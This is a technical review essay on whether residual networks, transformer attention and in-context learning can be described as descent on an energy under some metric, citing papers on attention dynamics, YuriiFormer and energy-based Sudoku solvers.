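Their performance also held up when Ale cut off observations for up to 500 steps, which Ale presents as evidence that geometry can replace explicit memory. But the geometric agents carry their internal state from step to step, and Ale describes their structure as recurrent. The feedforward agent, which has no memory, kept about 80% of its normal return in the worst case, so the task may not require much memory.

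One of the two geometric variants had the lowest error when Ale predicted its internal states many steps ahead. This predictability may be useful for planning, but a state that changes slowly is easy to predict whether or not it contains useful information. The geometric agents' states generally revealed less about the robot's physical state than the recurrent network's did, especially about its velocities.

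These experiments show that an agent with a learned metric can train successfully and match a recurrent network on some robustness tests. They don't isolate what the metric contributes. To do that, Ale would need to compare the agent with a copy that has the same encoder and potential but a fixed flat metric.

The agents provide very little evidence about cognition because Ale built the equation into them. The claim that fast directions correspond to intuition and slow ones to deliberation remains untested, since Ale did not compare either with how people think. To test the theory, someone would have to choose the potential and the metric first, then record the internal states of people, animals or networks not designed around the equation, and check whether those states move at the predicted velocities.

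## Is the passage through a network's layers a flow, and does attention descend an energy?

Researchers have derived both a potential and a metric in advance for a simplified form of attention. The derivation treats depth as continuous time, so it applies only to the extent that a stack of separate layers approximates a flow.

### What the continuous limit requires

A residual layer computes $x + f(x)$, which has the form of an Euler step. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, asked how far such a network can stray from the flow it resembles. They let depth run from 0 to 1, so that each of $N$ layers covers a stretch of $1/N$:

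$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \frac{1}{N}\, f(x_n, \theta_n)$$

A flow also needs velocities between the layers, so choose a smooth field $\varphi(x,s)$ that equals $f$ at every layer. An Euler step holds the velocity fixed for a whole layer. Along the flow, the velocity changes at the rate

$$a = \frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial x}\,\varphi$$

The first term comes from weights that differ from layer to layer, and the second from the state's movement. Ignoring this acceleration misplaces the state by about $a/2N^2$ per layer, or $a/2N$ over the whole network. Sander and colleagues proved a bound of this form. If the velocity depends on the state, the bound also contains a factor $(e^L-1)/L$, where $L$ limits how quickly the velocity changes with the state. For $L=5$ the factor is about 29.

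The limit therefore requires small updates and weights that vary smoothly with depth. If the weights jump by a fixed amount between neighbouring layers, $\partial\varphi/\partial s$ grows in proportion to $N$ and cancels the $1/N$ in the bound. In one of the paper's examples, the weights alternate between 1 and −1 and each layer adds $\theta^2/N$ to the state. Every layer adds $1/N$, so a network that starts at 0 ends at 1. In the flow that slides the weights smoothly between 1 and −1, the average of $\theta^2$ is one third, so the flow ends at 1/3 however many layers there are. (Interpolating the layers' outputs instead of their weights would repair this example, so the failure depends partly on which flow we compare with.)

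Training can preserve smoothness if the weights start out smooth. Sander and colleagues proved this for layers that multiply the state by a matrix, if the initial loss is small and neighbouring weights start within a distance of order $1/N$. Neighbouring layers then receive similar gradients, so their weights stay close throughout training and approach a smooth function of depth. The proof does not cover nonlinear layers.

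Their experiments with practical networks gave mixed results. Training normally uses a lot of memory to store the hidden states of every layer. If the layers approximate a flow, we can discard those states and recover them by running the flow backwards from the output. This method failed on a standard 101-layer image network, but it worked when the researchers first trained very deep networks with identical weights in every layer and then let the weights diverge. They also ran a simpler demonstration with 300 layers. Two paths of a flow can never meet at the same depth. A network that learned one function had smooth paths that never met, but a network that learned the negative of that function had paths that crossed.

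### Is the resemblance only algebraic?

Queiruga, Erichson and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks*, had already called the connection between residual networks and continuous systems "superficial at best". A residual layer's formula has the form of an Euler step, but a numerical method approximates a flow only if smaller steps give nearly the same answer. They argue that we should check this after training, because training adapts the weights to the step size.

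For example, suppose a single layer, which computes $x + f(x)$, has learned to turn $x$ into $-x$, so $f(x) = -2x$. If we replace the layer with two steps of half the size, each using the same $f$, the first step takes every input to 0 and the second leaves it there. The continuous flow gives about $0.14x$, so the layer produces the right answer only because it takes one full step.

Queiruga and colleagues propose an alternative, ContinuousNet, which stores the weights as a function of depth and computes the output with a more accurate integration method, such as Runge–Kutta, that samples the velocity several times per step. They report that they could reduce the number of steps after training with little or no loss of accuracy. There is no comparable way to turn an ordinary 100-layer residual network into a 50-layer one. Their objection is persuasive for ordinary residual networks, although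 some of these may still approximate a flow after training.

A transformer layer is slightly more complicated, because it applies attention and then a feed-forward block, a small network that processes each token separately. *A multilevel approach to accelerate the training of Transformers* (2025) nevertheless writes the whole layer as one Euler step of size 1. This size is only a choice of units. The important quantity is how much the velocity changes within a layer, which the formula does not show.

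The closest recent test on transformers is by Song and colleagues, who found that two summary coordinates of a document's hidden states nearly determine the next step on average. In all eight trained models, which have 28 to 48 layers, the typical path of these coordinates entered the same small region about a tenth of the way through the network and stayed there. Most of the 156 untrained runs drifted away from it. In the equation fitted to the trained models, the average motion near the centre of this region is inward along two separate directions, with no rotation. By the eigenvalue test, such motion could be steepest descent on some local potential.

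That is weak evidence for a flow in the full space. A path can look smooth in two coordinates while the weights change abruptly from layer to layer, and Song and colleagues did not compare the weights of neighbouring layers. The condition Sander and colleagues identified still seems to need a direct test on a large transformer.

### Attention as motion on a sphere

Attention computes a weighted average. For each token $i$, one head (one copy of the attention mechanism) gives every token $j$ a weight and adds the result to the hidden state $x_i$:

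$$x_i \;\leftarrow\; x_i + \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_j e^{\beta\langle Qx_i,\,Kx_j\rangle}\, Vx_j, \qquad Z_i = \sum_k e^{\beta\langle Qx_i,\,Kx_k\rangle}$$

The query matrix $Q$ and key matrix $K$ determine how strongly tokens attend to one another, and the value matrix $V$ determines what they pass on. Dividing by $Z_i$ (softmax normalization) makes the weights add up to 1. The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how sharply attention concentrates on the best-matching tokens.

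Transformers also rescale hidden states to control their lengths. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) idealizes this by treating each token as a particle moving on a sphere of radius 1. The basic model has one head, no feed-forward block and the same matrices at every depth. As the steps shrink, each token follows the part of its attention update that is tangent to the sphere. For a token at $x$ with update $y$, this part is $P_x y = y - \langle x,y\rangle x$, which removes the component of $y$ along $x$.

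Take the simplest case, in which $Q^\top K$ and $V$ are both the identity matrix. The equation of motion is

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \frac{1}{Z_i}\,P_{x_i}\!\left(\sum_j e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}\,x_j\right)$$

Now define the interaction energy

$$E = \frac{1}{2\beta}\sum_i\sum_j e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}$$

The inner product $\langle x_i,x_j\rangle$ is the cosine of the angle between two tokens, so $E$ is largest when all the tokens coincide. To differentiate $E$ with respect to $x_i$, note that each pair of tokens appears twice in the double sum, which cancels the factor of ½. The exponential supplies a factor of $\beta$, which cancels the $1/\beta$. This leaves

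$$\nabla_{x_i}E = \sum_j e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}\,x_j$$

Attention therefore moves each token along the gradient of $E$, projected onto the sphere and divided by $Z_i$. Without the division, this would be gradient ascent under the ordinary metric. Kuehn and Yoon (2026), in *Spectral Selection in Symmetric Self-Attention Dynamics*, set out how to absorb the division into the metric. If token $i$ moves by $u_i$, define the squared length of the whole displacement as

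$$\sum_i Z_i\,\|u_i\|^2$$

The inverse of this metric divides each token's gradient by $Z_i$, as attention does. The energy then rises at the rate $\sum_i Z_i\|dx_i/dt\|^2$, which is never negative. The equivalent falling potential is $J = -E$.

This metric is more informative than one built to fit a known motion, because it depends only on the tokens' positions and uses the $Z_i$ that attention already computes. A token with close neighbours has a large $Z_i$, so its movements are longer under this metric.

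### Two tokens at right angles

With two tokens at an angle $\phi$, we can follow the motion exactly. Each token gives the other the weight $1/(1+e^{\beta(1-\cos\phi)})$, and the tangential part of the pull has length $\sin\phi$. Since both tokens move,

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -\,\frac{2\sin\phi}{1+e^{\beta(1-\cos\phi)}}$$

At a right angle, the angle closes at $2/(1+e^\beta)$ radians per unit of time. This is 0.54 for $\beta=1$ and 0.013 for $\beta=5$. Integrating the equation gives the times in the last two columns:

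| $\beta$ | Speed at 90° | Speed at 20° | Time from 90° to 60° | Time from 90° to 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.29 | 14.5 | 18 |

At $\beta=5$, two tokens 20 degrees apart approach each other about 22 times as fast as two tokens at right angles. Tokens that start at right angles spend most of the time they take to meet closing the first 30 degrees. If tokens start in several tight groups, then, each group merges quickly while the groups hardly move. Kuehn and Yoon summarise a 2024 theorem showing that, with sharp enough attention, well-separated groups stay near their starting positions for a time that grows exponentially with $\beta$. Mathematicians call such a state metastable because it lasts a long time but isn't permanent.

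In the idealized model, the tokens often converge to a single point. If all the tokens start in the same open hemisphere, and its pole is taken as "up", the lowest token moves towards a weighted average of tokens at least as high as itself, so the lowest height never falls. Geshkovski and colleagues used this observation to prove that all the tokens then converge to one point. If there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, randomly placed tokens almost surely share a hemisphere. In three or more dimensions, convergence holds for almost every starting position when the query, key and value matrices are all identity matrices.

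The hemisphere result requires $V$ to be the identity but allows any $Q$ and $K$. For most choices of those matrices, attention does not follow the gradient of $E$, yet the tokens still merge because each one keeps moving towards an average of the others. So a cluster in a real network is not by itself evidence that the network descends an energy.

### Which matrices give a gradient flow?

For general matrices, write $B = Q^\top K$ and replace the exponent in $E$ with $\beta\langle x_i, Bx_j\rangle$. Differentiating with respect to $x_i$ now gives

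$$\tfrac12\sum_j\left(e^{\beta\langle x_i,Bx_j\rangle}\,B\,x_j + e^{\beta\langle x_j,Bx_i\rangle}\,B^\top x_j\right)$$

The first term describes token $i$ attending to $j$, and the second describes $j$ attending to $i$. An attention update for token $i$ contains only the first kind of term, with $V$ in place of $B$. The two expressions agree if

$$Q^\top K = V = V^\top$$

Tokens then score each other equally, and the value matrix matches the scores.

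Even under this condition, the tokens need not merge. Kuehn and Yoon show that whether they move together or apart depends on the eigenvalues of $V$. If one positive eigenvalue is larger in absolute value than all the others, tokens that start close enough to its eigenvector align with it. If all the eigenvalues are negative, two tokens generally move to opposite ends of the eigenvector of the most negative eigenvalue.

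*Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (Tomihari and Karakida, 2025) relaxes the condition slightly. For a single head, it allows $Q^\top K$ to be asymmetric as long as the antisymmetric part has no effect on any combination of the starting tokens. The value matrix must still equal the symmetric part of $Q^\top K$. The paper also constructs an energy for several heads, but this requires the heads to use mutually orthogonal directions and does not constrain the tokens to the sphere.

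### Several heads

Trained transformers run many heads in parallel and add their outputs. Pendharkar (2026), in *Gradient Flow Structure and Quantitative Dynamics of Multi-Head Self-Attention*, gives each head $h$ its own symmetric score matrix $M_h$ and sets its value matrix equal to $M_h$. Without softmax normalization, the sum of the heads' energies then never falls, in flat space or on the sphere, because the combined velocity is the gradient of the combined energy. The result still holds when the value and score matrices differ slightly, and the allowed difference depends on how fast the tokens are moving.

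The obstruction appears when we track each head's energy separately. Suppose two heads act on orthogonal sets of directions. In flat space, if the score matrices are projections onto those directions, neither head interferes with the other's energy. But every token on the sphere has length 1, so if the second head lengthens the part of a token in its own directions, the part in the first head's directions has to shrink. This can lower the first head's energy even though the total energy rises. Pendharkar calls the terms that cause this "radial shadows" because they come from the part of each head's output that points along the token's own position.

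Pendharkar gives a sufficient condition for every head's energy to rise. The condition limits the size of the shadows, and the paper shows that it eventually fails as the tokens cluster. The paper also calculates a critical temperature for this condition, but the formula has limited use because it assumes that every head's score matrix is the same positive multiple of the identity. Such heads cannot act on orthogonal directions. They also have identical energies, so each head's energy rises whenever the total does, at any temperature.

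Pendharkar extends the result for the total energy to softmax attention, but assumes that all heads share one normalizer. In real networks each head has its own, and the total energy can then fall. This happens, for example, with two tokens at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, $\beta=20$, and two heads with score matrices $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.1,-2)$ and matching value matrices.

Before normalization, the heads pull the first token along the second axis with strengths 1 and −2, so the gradient of the total energy along that axis is −1. Attention divides these strengths by the token's normalizers, 2 and about 8.4, so the token moves at $1/2 - 2/8.4 \approx 0.26$, against the gradient. This lowers the energy by about 0.26 per unit of time (up to a common factor), while the second token's motion raises it by only 0.01. Pendharkar's energy therefore falls in this example, though some other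 quantity might still rise.

For several heads, it also remains open whether complete clusters are the only stable resting places.

### How trained transformers differ

Developers do not impose $Q^\top K = V$ or symmetry on a language model. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) acknowledges that learned matrices need not be symmetric. It conjectures that the symmetric part determines the long-run behaviour, but leaves the general case to future work.

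Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, found that encoder-only models, which read a whole text at once, do better on language tasks when training starts from symmetric matrices. This improvement doesn't establish that the matrices stay symmetric during training, or that the value matrix comes to match them.

Most models that generate text use a causal mask, which prevents a token from attending to later ones. Influence then runs in one direction, as in temporal-difference learning, and the update fails the symmetry test. In the earlier example of two tokens with identity matrices, the first token now attends only to itself and stays still, while the second turns towards it at half the earlier speed, 0.27 radians per unit of time for $\beta=1$. The tokens still merge, although the update is no longer the gradient of the interaction energy.

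Feed-forward blocks bring their own condition. Such a block adds $W\sigma(Ax+b)$ to each token, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. Its Jacobian is

$$W\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma'(Ax+b)\big)\,A$$

This is symmetric if $W = A^\top$, but developers train $W$ and $A$ separately. Each layer also has its own matrices, so even if each layer took a step down its own potential, no fixed quantity would have to fall across the network.

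Most clustering theorems describe the limit of infinite time, but real networks have finite depth. If one layer counts as one unit of time, a trained model runs for at most about 100 units. At $\beta=10$, two tokens at right angles would need more than 170 units to move one degree closer together. The early, metastable phase is therefore more relevant to real networks than the final cluster.

Alcalde, Riedl and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime*, analysed this early phase for a very large number of tokens and sharp attention. They proved that if $VB^\top$ is symmetric, the tokens first move towards its leading eigenvectors and stay close to them until a time proportional to $\log\beta$. In their simulations, the tokens later regrouped around eigenvectors of $V$. The symmetry condition is weaker than $Q^\top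 K = V$, so the result covers some attention that isn't a gradient flow of $E$. It still assumes one head, no mask, no feed-forward blocks and the same matrices at every layer.

Measurements by Song and colleagues give a rough check on how much clustering occurs in trained models. In the later layers, the tokens of a typical document varied along about 117 effective directions. Tokens merged into $k$ tight clusters can vary along at most $k-1$ directions, so if the tokens had merged this way, there would have to be at least 118 clusters. Since the documents contained up to 16,384 tokens, they could have formed many small clusters, but they had not collapsed into a few. Song and colleagues found drift towards collapse in most untrained networks with small initial weights, and drift towards noise in most of those with large ones. The final state in the theorems therefore resembles the behaviour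 of some untrained transformers more than that of trained ones.

Tomihari and Karakida found another departure from descent in networks that apply the same attention layer repeatedly. They measured the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby states separate as the layer repeats. A negative exponent means that nearby states converge, as they would near an ordinary minimum of a potential. In the best-performing networks, the largest exponent was close to zero, between convergence and instability. They also found that normalization reduces oscillation, but this doesn't guarantee that the motion descends an energy. Some other models do descend a learned energy, because researchers designed them to minimize it.

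### A new architecture from the energy view

The particle model doesn't match every part of a trained network, but it explains why repeated averaging makes tokens alike and why sharper attention delays this. It has also suggested changes to the transformer itself. *YuriiFormer* (Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2026) describes the clearest example. Polyanskiy and Rigollet had earlier helped develop the particle model.

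Zimin and colleagues treat attention as a gradient step on the interaction energy and the feed-forward block as a gradient step on a second energy, which depends on each token separately. A standard layer takes these steps one after the other, like plain gradient descent on the sum of the two energies. Optimization theory offers faster methods, so they replaced the plain steps with Nesterov's accelerated method.

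Each token now carries a velocity as well as a hidden state. The network computes attention at a point a short way along the velocity from the current state, uses the result to update the velocity, and then moves the state by the new velocity. The feed-forward block repeats the procedure. The number of attention and feed-forward calculations stays the same.

They trained a 12-layer model and a 24-layer model on 14.75 billion tokens of web text, giving every version the same data in the same order. They also tested a simpler momentum method that doesn't look ahead. The last two columns give the 24-layer model's accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning by asking for the best continuation of a passage, and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions:

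| Update rule | Loss, 12 layers | Loss, 24 layers | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.990 | 2.758 | 35.5% | 45.4% |
| Momentum without look-ahead | 2.925 | 2.705 | 37.1% | 49.0% |
| Nesterov | 2.920 | 2.702 | 36.8% | 48.5% |

The standard errors are about 0.5 points for HellaSwag and 1 point for ARC-Easy. Both momentum methods improved on the standard transformer at both sizes, and also did so on a smaller dataset of children's stories. The look-ahead step, which distinguishes Nesterov's method, made almost no difference.

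The momentum models learn a separate table of starting velocities, with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. In the small model, a second table as large as the ordinary embedding table would add about 39 million parameters. Zimin and colleagues give a total of 124 million for both the standard and the momentum versions, which is too small to include the second table. Looking up a vector takes little computation, but the extra parameters could account for some of the improvement.

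The energy view led to a useful design here, which is a point in its favour, but the gain doesn't show that ordinary transformers descend an energy. A velocity gives the network a second route for carrying information between layers, and that could help even if no energy existed. A fairer test of the energy explanation would compare YuriiFormer with a network that has the same extra table and a second route of the same size, but an update rule that doesn't come from optimization. Zimin and colleagues call optimization algorithms "design analogies rather than literal solvers", and they do not think that a transformer consistently raises or lowers one fixed energy.

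## Does a model carry out gradient descent on an objective while it answers?

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt while their parameters stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word will usually translate the fourth. One proposed explanation is that the layers perform gradient descent on a small model that exists only in the hidden states, using the prompt's examples as training data.

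Researchers can test this claim because it specifies the objective, which is the error on the examples. A proof can show that some set of weights would make a transformer perform gradient descent, and an experiment can show that training on a toy task produces such weights. But only tests on models trained on ordinary text can show whether ordinary language models do this.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

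*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) removes the softmax from attention to make the algebra exact. Attention then gives each token the sum of the other tokens' values, weighted by their raw scores. Each example token holds an input $x_i$ and its label $y_i$, and the last token holds a query $x_q$ whose label is missing.

Suppose the inputs and labels are single numbers and the small model is $y = wx$, with loss

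$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w x_i - y_i)^2$$

Starting from $w=0$, one gradient step gives $w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for the query is then

$$w_1 x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_q x_i)\, y_i$$

Linear attention also computes the right-hand side if the score is $x_q x_i$, the value is $y_i$ and the layer scales its output by $\eta/N$.

The examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ fit $y=2x$, so the right answer for a query of 3 is 6. With a learning rate of 0.2, one gradient step moves the weight $w$ in $y=wx$ from 0 to 1, which predicts 3. Attention gives the examples scores of 3 and 6, multiplies the scores by the labels to get 6 and 24, and scales the total of 30 by 0.1, which also gives 3.

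The layer updates the example tokens too, replacing each label with the error that remains, here 1 and 2. A second layer with the same weights adds $0.1\times(3\times1+6\times2) = 1.5$, for a prediction of 4.5. Two gradient steps give the same number. (In the actual construction, the query token stores the prediction with a minus sign, which the output stage reverses.)

For a single layer, this calculation can be described either as gradient descent or as a sum of labels, each weighted by how well its input matches the query. Von Oswald and colleagues note that it is closely related to kernel smoothing, a statistical method that averages nearby labels. The gradient description is more informative when there are several layers, because each layer must work on the errors left by the previous one.

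### What training finds on toy tasks

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems, each with a new random linear function and ten examples. Each input had ten numbers. The trained layer had the same loss as one step of gradient descent with a well-chosen learning rate, and the two gave almost identical predictions. Averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones left the loss unchanged, which suggests that training had found the same solution up to rescaling. The match also held for inputs on a different scale from those in training.

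They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, a term from AI safety research for a learned network that itself runs an optimization. Its objective is the error on the prompt's examples, which is separate from the loss used to train the network.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved a related result. They assumed normally distributed inputs and a random linear function for each prompt. For a single linear layer, the training loss is then lowest when the layer performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which uses a different step size in each direction. If the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ along direction $i$ and the prompt has $n$ examples, the best step size in that direction is

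$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

With many examples, the best step approaches $1/\lambda_i$, which nearly solves the problem in one step. With few examples, the best step is shorter because a small sample gives an unreliable gradient. For inputs of ten numbers with variance 1 in every direction, the best step is about 0.48 with ten examples and 0.99 with a thousand.

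A preconditioner is the inverse of a metric, so this layer takes a steepest-descent step under a metric that the data distribution and the number of examples determine in advance. Zhang and colleagues soon proved that gradient descent on the layer's weights reaches this minimum.

The theory is weaker for deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues proved that at certain critical points of the training loss, a network with $L$ layers performs $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent. They didn't prove that these points minimize the loss or that training reaches them, although the weights of a trained three-layer network had the predicted structure.

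These experiments show that training can produce gradient descent inside a network. But both groups trained their networks specifically to solve regression problems from examples, and a single linear layer probably has few other useful ways to solve them.

### Tests on pretrained language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that results like these are weak evidence about models trained on ordinary text. The factor $\eta/N$, for example, would require the weights to change with the number of examples in the prompt. The construction would also require more than 99.99% of the query and key weights to be zero in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues measured far fewer near zero.

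The sparsity argument is weaker than it looks because a change of coordinates can make a sparse matrix dense without changing what the layer computes. A dense matrix could therefore perform the same step.

Shen and colleagues have a better argument, based on the order of the examples. Full-batch gradient descent adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order makes no difference. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably. They varied more than the outputs of models fine-tuned on the examples with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, which can also depend on order. This rules out an exact match with full-batch descent, but a model could still approximate descent while giving some positions more weight.

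Shen and colleagues also compared giving LLaMA-7B one to eight examples in its prompt with fine-tuning it on the same examples for 200 passes. The tasks were classifying news stories, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and, in two tests, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In some runs they trained the whole model, and in others only the value matrix of one layer, where von Oswald and colleagues' construction stores the small model.

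They then compared the ten most probable next tokens under each method. On news stories, reordering the examples in a prompt changed fewer of these tokens than switching from prompting to fine-tuning did. Prompting was usually more accurate than fine-tuning, which reached 42% accuracy on news stories with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%.

This is good evidence that prompting a model is not equivalent to fine-tuning it. It is weaker evidence against gradient descent on a small model within the hidden states, because a few steps on that small model need not resemble 200 passes of training on LLaMA's own weights. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every part of the network for such a model.

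Deutch, Magar and colleagues examined the main positive evidence from real language models in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023). That evidence came from Dai and colleagues, who had reported earlier in 2023 that examples in the prompt change a model's attention outputs in roughly the same direction as fine-tuning on them does. Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same kind of model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, and found two problems.

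One problem was that the similarity measure scaled every output vector to length 1 before calculating how it had changed. Suppose the prompt and fine-tuning each add an unrelated random vector whose squared length is three times that of the original output. The two changes have a cosine similarity of about 0, but the scaling raises it to 0.25.

The other problem was the lack of an untrained network as a baseline. An untrained network cannot learn from examples in its prompt, so any similarity it shows has some other cause. Without the scaling, the similarity of the changes in attention output, averaged over five datasets, was about 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained network, which provides no evidence of a match. A second measure, based on changes in attention scores, provides little evidence, since it averaged 0.22 for the trained network and 0.15 for the untrained one.

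Deutch and colleagues also point out that when a model processes a prompt, each layer's output depends only on the layers below it. In fine-tuning, the update to a layer also depends on the layers above, because errors travel backwards through them. They tried a version of gradient descent that updates each layer using only its own prediction of the next token. Over six datasets, this raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs, and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention scores. The modified version may therefore fit somewhat better, but the similarity is still low.

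### Restoring the softmax

Later work has made the toy setting more realistic. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) restored the softmax and replaced regression with classification. The classes are regions of a sphere, and the regions change with every prompt. The network sees labelled points from each region and has to classify a new point.

They proved that one softmax attention layer can perform a step of kernel gradient descent, which adjusts a function made of smooth bumps centred on the examples. They then trained one-layer networks on the task and reported that the networks used this solution. Softmax attention outperformed linear attention in the harder settings because it can adjust the width of the bumps as well as the learning rate.

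The learning rate in this result is unusual because it depends on the query. It is smaller when many examples lie close to the query, so each question has its own learning rate. In ordinary gradient descent, by contrast, one update produces one function, which then answers every question. Multiplying out their formula gives the class scores

$$c\,\sum_{i} a_i\, y_i$$

where $a_i$ is the attention weight on example $i$, $y_i$ is a vector that marks its class, and $c$ is a constant. This is an average of the labels, weighted by attention. For one layer, then, the gradient description and the averaging description give identical predictions, so no measurement of the output could tell them apart. The networks were also trained for this one task, so Shen and colleagues' objection still applies. Whether pretrained language models perform even approximate gradient descent on their examples remains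 open, and the direct tests so far mostly count against it.

### Networks that descend a learned energy by design

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by building descent into the network. Many call the result an energy-based model, but a model can have an energy without descending it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) shows that classifiers, image generators and ordinary language models all qualify as energy-based, because any probability $p$ can be written as an energy $-\log p$. The energy of a text is then the sum of $-\log p$ over its tokens. No term is negative, so the energy never falls as a language model writes.

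Gladstone and colleagues' Energy-Based Transformers (2025) do minimize an energy when they answer. The network scores a candidate prediction and then adjusts that prediction to lower the score. Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, apply descent to a hidden state $z$ instead. For a puzzle $x$, a small transformer computes an energy $E(z;x)$, and the state moves by

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \alpha\,\nabla_z E(z_t; x)$$

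In practice, each step also adds random noise and rescales the state to a fixed length, so the energy can rise on some steps. The model stops when the gradient is small and then reads its answer from the state. It can also run several times from different random starts and keep the answer with the lowest energy.

The main test was Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of hard Sudoku puzzles in which an answer counts only if all 81 cells are right. After training on variations of 1,000 puzzles, the model solved 99.4% of more than 400,000 test puzzles in one run, and 99.9% when it used the lowest-energy answer from five runs. On Maze-Hard, which requires finding the shortest path through a maze, it scored 87.4%, within the error margin of the best earlier result.

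Runs that ended in a correct answer also reached lower energies and smaller gradients than runs that failed. Choosing the answer with the lowest energy worked nearly as well as choosing with access to the solutions.

Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of the energy by replacing the gradient step with a directly learned update and keeping the rest of the set-up. Accuracy fell from 98.96% to 60.05%. This drop overstates the advantage of an energy, because they had designed the rest of the set-up around descent. Looped Flows, a model that repeats a learned update without an energy, scored 97.9%. Descent alone was not enough for high accuracy either, since accuracy fell to 45.32% when the researchers kept the energy but removed a part of the training loss that favours the state settling only on correct answers.

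### Sudoku with a forty-year-old energy

The puzzles themselves may be easier than these scores suggest. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, solved them with a learned version of an energy that Hopfield and Tank designed in the 1980s. In their model, CRAM, each cell $i$ holds a list of probabilities $p_i$ for its possible values. The energy is

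$$E = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i p_i^\top \log p_i + \frac12\sum_{i\neq j} p_i^\top K_{ij}\,p_j + \sum_i B_i^\top p_i$$

The table $K_{ij}$ gives the penalty for each pair of values in cells $i$ and $j$, and $B_i$ gives the penalty for each value in cell $i$ alone. On a completed board the first term is zero, so the energy is the total penalty for the chosen values.

CRAM learns these costs from solved puzzles, and training takes a fraction of a second because it never has to run the search. Hoover and colleagues retrained several other models for comparison, including two that repeat a learned update without an explicit energy, the Tiny Recursive Model and Tiny Recursive Message Passing. Their mazes came from Maze-Unique, in which only one path connects the endpoints:

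| Model | Explicit energy? | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Unique | Training time for Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | No | 85.73% | 92.23% | 2.5 hours |
| Tiny Recursive Message Passing | No | 99.87% | 99.23% | 9 hours |
| Energy-Based Reasoner | Yes | 99.85% | 89.80% | 2.8 hours |
| CRAM, learned costs | Yes | 99.996% | 100% | 0.04 seconds |
| CRAM, costs set by hand | Yes | 100% | 100% | None |

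A network without an energy function did about as well as the Energy-Based Reasoner on Sudoku and probably better on mazes, although the Energy-Based Reasoner's maze score varied by about 6 points between training runs. Applying a learned update repeatedly can therefore be enough for these tasks.

In every Sudoku run, CRAM learned an energy that penalizes equal digits in exactly the 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box. This energy measures violations of the rules, which explains why lowering it solves the puzzle.

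The continuous version of CRAM is also an exact Riemannian gradient flow. Hoover and colleagues store each cell's state as a vector $v_i$, with $p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta v_i)$, and move $v_i$ against the gradient of the energy with respect to $p_i$. If $\tau$ is the time constant, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = -\frac{\beta}{\tau}\left(\mathrm{diag}(p_i) - p_i p_i^\top\right)\nabla_{p_i}E$$

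For changes that keep the probabilities adding up to 1, the matrix in brackets is the inverse of the Fisher information metric, so both the potential and the metric are explicit. However, Hoover and colleagues obtained their scores with a random search that updates one cell at a time and sometimes accepts a higher energy to escape a local minimum. The scores support using the energy as a guide to the answer, but they don't test the flow.

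Hoover and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from these benchmarks. An energy function set by hand, with a single penalty value, solves every Sudoku in the test set, so a high score shows only that a model has learned a few rules about pairs of cells. Solving Maze-Hard requires representing each cell's distance from the goal, which the simple energy function cannot do, so CRAM needed extra hidden variables. None of these experiments involved reasoning in language.

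### When lower energy does not mean a better answer

A network can also lower a learned energy without improving its answer. In *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories*, Johansson (2026) built a system that encodes a problem as a vector, adjusts a series of hidden vectors by gradient descent on a learned energy, and decodes the answer from the last one. He tested it on arithmetic, logic and shortest-path problems.

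In arithmetic, the correlation between the final energy and the size of the error was 0.073, so the energy accounted for about half a percent of the variation in error. But the energy was almost flat and hardly fell, and the system had not learned to do arithmetic even without the descent step. The low correlation therefore shows that training failed to produce a useful energy, but it does not test whether descending a useful one would help.

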